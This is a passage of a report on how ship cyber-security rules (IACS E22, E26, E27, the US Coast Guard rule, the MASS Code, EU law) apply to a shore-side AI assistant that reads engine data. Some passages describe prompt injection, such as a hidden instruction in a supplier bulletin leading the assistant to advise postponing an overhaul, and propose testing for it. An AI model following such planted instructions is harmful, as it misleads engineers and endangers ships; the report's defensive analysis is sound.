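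E27 lists 30 security capabilities for every system in scope and 11 more for systems connected to untrusted networks. One of the 11 requires checking the "syntax, length and content" of incoming data that could affect how the system acts.

IACS's *UR E22* (2023) covers software throughout a ship's life, including how companies manage changes to it. It sorts systems into three categories by how dangerous a failure could be and how soon. A failure in category I is not dangerous, one in category II could eventually become dangerous, and one in category III could be dangerous immediately. Software that controls propulsion or steering belongs in category III.

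### An assistant ashore that reads engine data

Suppose a shipping company signed a contract in 2025 for a new container ship. Sensors on the engine measure temperatures, pressures and fuel flow. A server on board collects the readings and sends a copy to the office by satellite every ten minutes. An engineer in the office asks an assistant why the ship burned more fuel this week, and the assistant queries the copy.

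The table shows how this link would appear in the documents that the classification society reviews. The shipyard is normally the "systems integrator", the party responsible for making the ship's systems work together.

| Document | Who prepares it | What it would show about the link |
|---|---|---|
| Description of security capabilities | Supplier of the engine system | Any connection to an untrusted network and how the system meets the 11 extra requirements |
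| Zones and conduit diagram | Shipyard | The engine's zone, the data server and the route to the satellite terminal |
| Cyber security design description | Shipyard | The link's purpose, protocol and data flow, and the firewall rules |
| Vessel asset inventory | Shipyard, then the owner | Equipment and software versions on board, and the network to shore |
| Ship cyber resilience test procedure | Shipyard, then the owner | How to test the link and which results are acceptable |
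| Ship cyber security and resilience program | Owner | How the owner manages remote access, updates, firewalls and incidents |

Before delivery, the shipyard tests the link while a surveyor from the classification society watches. The shipyard must show that only documented traffic crosses the boundary and that nobody can force the connection down to a less secure protocol. It also disconnects the networks between zones to show that the engine's systems keep working. The society may waive some tests if the supplier passed them when the equipment was certified.

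The owner submits the security program before the ship's first annual survey and then shows records that the crew has followed it. At later annual surveys, the classification society may ask for these records again. When the classification certificate is due for renewal, normally after five years, the owner repeats certain tests in front of a surveyor.

If the owner adds the link after delivery, the change has to go through E22's change procedure. The owner updates the diagram, the inventory and the test procedure and sends the society the updated documents.

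It matters which side starts the transfer. In this example the ship sends its readings out, which probably counts as communication with an untrusted network but not as remote access. If the assistant queried the ship's server directly, someone on board would have to accept the connection. With 24 questions a day, each in a new session, the engineer on watch would get one request an hour on average. The company would be tempted to leave one session open all day, and the crew's consent would then mean little. Sending out a copy of the readings avoids this problem. E26 also permits connecting zones through data diodes.

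All of these documents and tests cover the ship's side of the link. The assistant is ashore, in what E26 calls an untrusted network, so the surveyor checks that the ship is protected from it and has no reason to check the assistant itself. The company could replace the language model, connect it to email or let it write maintenance orders for the whole fleet without changing the zone diagram.

This division is sensible for protecting the engine from intruders. But a hidden instruction in a supplier's bulletin could lead the assistant to advise the office to postpone an overhaul. E26 and E27 offer no protection against this, because the ship would receive the bad maintenance plan from its own company.

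### If the assistant can change a setting

If the company lets the assistant adjust the temperature set-point for the engine's cooling water, commands will travel to the ship. The firewall will then need a rule that admits them, and the owner will need the classification society to review the new design.

The assistant's software would have to identify itself to the engine system, because E27 requires authentication of software processes as well as people. The multi-factor rule applies only to human users. An assistant that connects with a digital certificate could therefore comply without anyone confirming the login on a phone.

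The crew would have to approve access, but this requirement doesn't clearly extend to each command. An officer who accepts a connection in the morning may have allowed every adjustment the assistant makes that day. A careful owner would require separate approval for each change.

Input validation would stop some errors. If the permitted range is 75 to 90 degrees, the engine system should reject a command for 900. But it would accept 89 when the right value is 80, because 89 is within the range.

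E27 also requires outputs to go to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The designer can choose no power, a fixed value or the last known value. Keeping the last known value would be a poor choice here, because it could preserve the effect of a bad command that arrived just before the link failed. E26 calls more generally for systems to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", and allows that condition to differ between the open sea and a port approach. Local controls must also work independently of the remote system, so an engineer standing next to the engine could still correct the temperature.

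The hardest question is whether the model counts as part of the ship's control software. If it does, the society could ask for the documentation and tests in E22, and each new version of the model would be a software change. That procedure would be hard to follow if the provider updated the model every few weeks. The owner could argue that the model is not part of the control software because it only proposes changes, as a power company might argue under the NERC standards. IACS does not appear to have settled the question, so the owner should ask the society before building anything.

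### What an older ship escapes

A ship contracted on 30 June 2024 does not have to meet E26 or E27, even if the yard delivers it in 2027. Merchant ships often sail for 25 years or more, so ships exempt from these requirements could still be in service after 2050.

The company could install the same satellite link on an older ship without a zone diagram, a witnessed test of the link or a technical means for the crew to refuse remote access, unless the flag state or an older class rule required them. It would still have to consider the link in its safety management system. An auditor might find one paragraph about the link in a manual, compared with six documents and a set of test results for a new ship.

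Older ships may also need the protection more. The iTrust researchers list links between office and operational systems, weak passwords, default settings, outdated software and open USB ports among the major weaknesses on ships. They visited only two vessels, an oil tanker and a container ship, and drew the rest of their evidence from published incidents and guidance, so their list can't show how common each weakness is.

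Since 1 June 2025, the American classification society ABS has offered an optional notation, a mark on the ship's class certificate, for existing ships that meet a version of E26. Charterers and insurers could ask for such a notation before a ship sends engine data to an assistant, although no law requires them to.

E26 also lets the classification society exempt a system on a new ship, but only if the system has no network connection to anything else and a risk assessment shows that it poses no cyber risk to safe operation. An engine system that sends data ashore by satellite would not qualify.

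### The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule

The United States has gone further than IMO by making detailed cyber measures compulsory. The Coast Guard's rule, published in January 2025, took effect on 16 July that year. It covers US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore facilities that already need a security plan under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002. The rule exempts foreign-flagged ships but covers the American terminals where they load and unload.

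| Date in the 2025 rule | Duty |
|---|---|
| From 16 July 2025 | Report serious cyber incidents |
| 12 January 2026 | Complete the first round of staff training |
| 16 July 2027 | Appoint a cybersecurity officer, complete an assessment and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval |

When the Coast Guard published the rule, it also asked whether ships should get two to five more years to comply. Shipowners should therefore check whether the 2027 deadline still applies.

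Under this rule, a container terminal operator must keep a list of approved software, separate its office and operational networks, log and monitor the connections between them, and monitor remote connections by outside companies. If the terminal used an assistant to read crane data, the operator would have to include the assistant's link to the crane system in its network records and supervise any vendor who maintained the link remotely.

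When the plan comes up for renewal, the rule also requires a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. It does not specifically require them to hide instructions in a cargo document and see what the assistant does, but the operator can add this to the testers' contract, probably at little cost compared with the rest of the test.

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships on 21 May 2026 (IMO, 2026). The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) confirms that the code is not mandatory. It will stay voluntary for at least two years while governments try it out, according to Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous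 ships*.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes the code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships. These ships must be as safe and secure as conventional ones, and the existing binding conventions still apply to them. The code is goal-based, which means it sets the result a ship must achieve and lets designers choose how to achieve it. A designer who uses a language model would have to show that the ship is safe with it, but a code of this kind is unlikely to contain a specific test for hidden instructions.

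The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft of the code, explains that the code covers remotely operated or autonomous ships, whether or not anyone is on board. The draft defines autonomous ships as those with equipment or systems designed to work "without human assistance or interaction".

An assistant that only reads engine data would not make a ship autonomous. Letting it change the cooling-water temperature from ashore comes closer, but adjusting one auxiliary setting is still far from operating the ship. Semantic Lookout, a research prototype that picks an evasive path for the ship to follow until a remote operator takes over, is a much clearer case of autonomy. If it were used on an international cargo ship, the shipowner would have good reason to follow the code, if only because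 the flag state would want some basis for approval.

### How EU law treats ships and ports

The EU's three main laws on AI and cybersecurity were described earlier for energy companies, and they apply to shipping with some large exceptions.

NIS2 covers medium-sized and large shipping companies but explicitly excludes their individual ships. It also covers port authorities, companies that run equipment inside ports, and services that direct ship traffic. In the satellite example, a shipping company in Hamburg would have to manage the risks of the assistant in its office, including those from the model provider. NIS2 therefore covers roughly the shore-side risks that E26 does not. A company in a country without a similar law could run the same assistant with no outside check on the shore side.

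The AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic and the supply of electricity, but not shipping. An assistant in a shipping office is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk on that ground, even if it recommends routes. AI that a port uses as a safety component in supplying electricity to moored ships might count.

A separate EU directive covers marine equipment, such as radar and fire detectors, on EU-flagged ships. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in that equipment, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical standards under the directive. A radar maker that adds an AI safety function should therefore watch those standards for new duties.

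The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes equipment covered by the Marine Equipment Directive. It applies to ordinary software and hardware sold in the EU, so it would probably cover a commercial MCP server for engine data if the directive doesn't.

| EU law | Shipping company's office | Ship and its equipment | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Covered if medium-sized or large | Individual ships excluded | Port authorities, operators of port equipment and traffic services covered |
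| AI Act's high-risk rules | Probably not covered | Marine equipment handled through its own directive | Probably not covered, except perhaps for electricity supply |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covers products bought from a maker | Marine-directive equipment excluded, other products covered | Covers products bought from a maker |

### Classification societies' guidance on AI

Some classification societies have begun to offer assurance for AI, which is evidence that others can examine to confirm that a system meets stated requirements. DNV, a Norwegian society, published a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in 2023. Its general method is to break the question of whether a system deserves trust into specific claims and support each with evidence.

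For the satellite example, one claim might be that no text the assistant reads can change an engine setting. The firewall rules and a test of the one-way link would support this well. Another claim might be that the assistant reports fuel consumption correctly. This is much harder to support, because the evidence would have to come from many test questions, including some where a sensor has failed or a document contains a false figure.

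A recommended practice binds an owner only if a contract or class rule refers to it. It is also a general method for all kinds of AI, but an operator of a language model needs to know which attacks to try and how many successful attacks are too many. No classification society appears to have published a standard set of injection attacks or a maximum success rate. If one did, it could add the test to the procedures suppliers already follow under E27, where a surveyor watches the tests and compares the results with limits agreed beforehand.

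### Cost and feasibility for owners and crews

Shipowners have said more in public about cyber rules in general than about assistants. INTERCARGO, which represents owners of dry-bulk ships, reports that its members actively support IMO's 2017 resolution and regularly share their experiences. That statement expresses goodwill but doesn't cover the cost of compliance. Public figures on how much E26 adds to the price of a ship seem scarce.

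The compliance burden varies greatly with the size of the company. IMO accepts that ships with few digital systems may need only a simple version of its guidelines. The Coast Guard lets one person serve as cybersecurity officer for several ships or facilities and allows owners to apply for waivers. A company with six vessels would still need someone who understands firewalls and engine controls and can explain both to a surveyor.

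Under E26, much of the daily work falls to the crew, who accept remote connections, control visitors' devices, keep records and practise responding to attacks. Few merchant ships carry a computer specialist, so these tasks usually go to officers who already stand watches. The iTrust team interviewed crew members during its ship visits and lists a lack of crew awareness among the main weaknesses, but it warns that awareness is only a first step and that ships also need technical barriers. An assistant that works from a copy ashore adds the least work for the crew, since they have no connections to approve and no commands to check.
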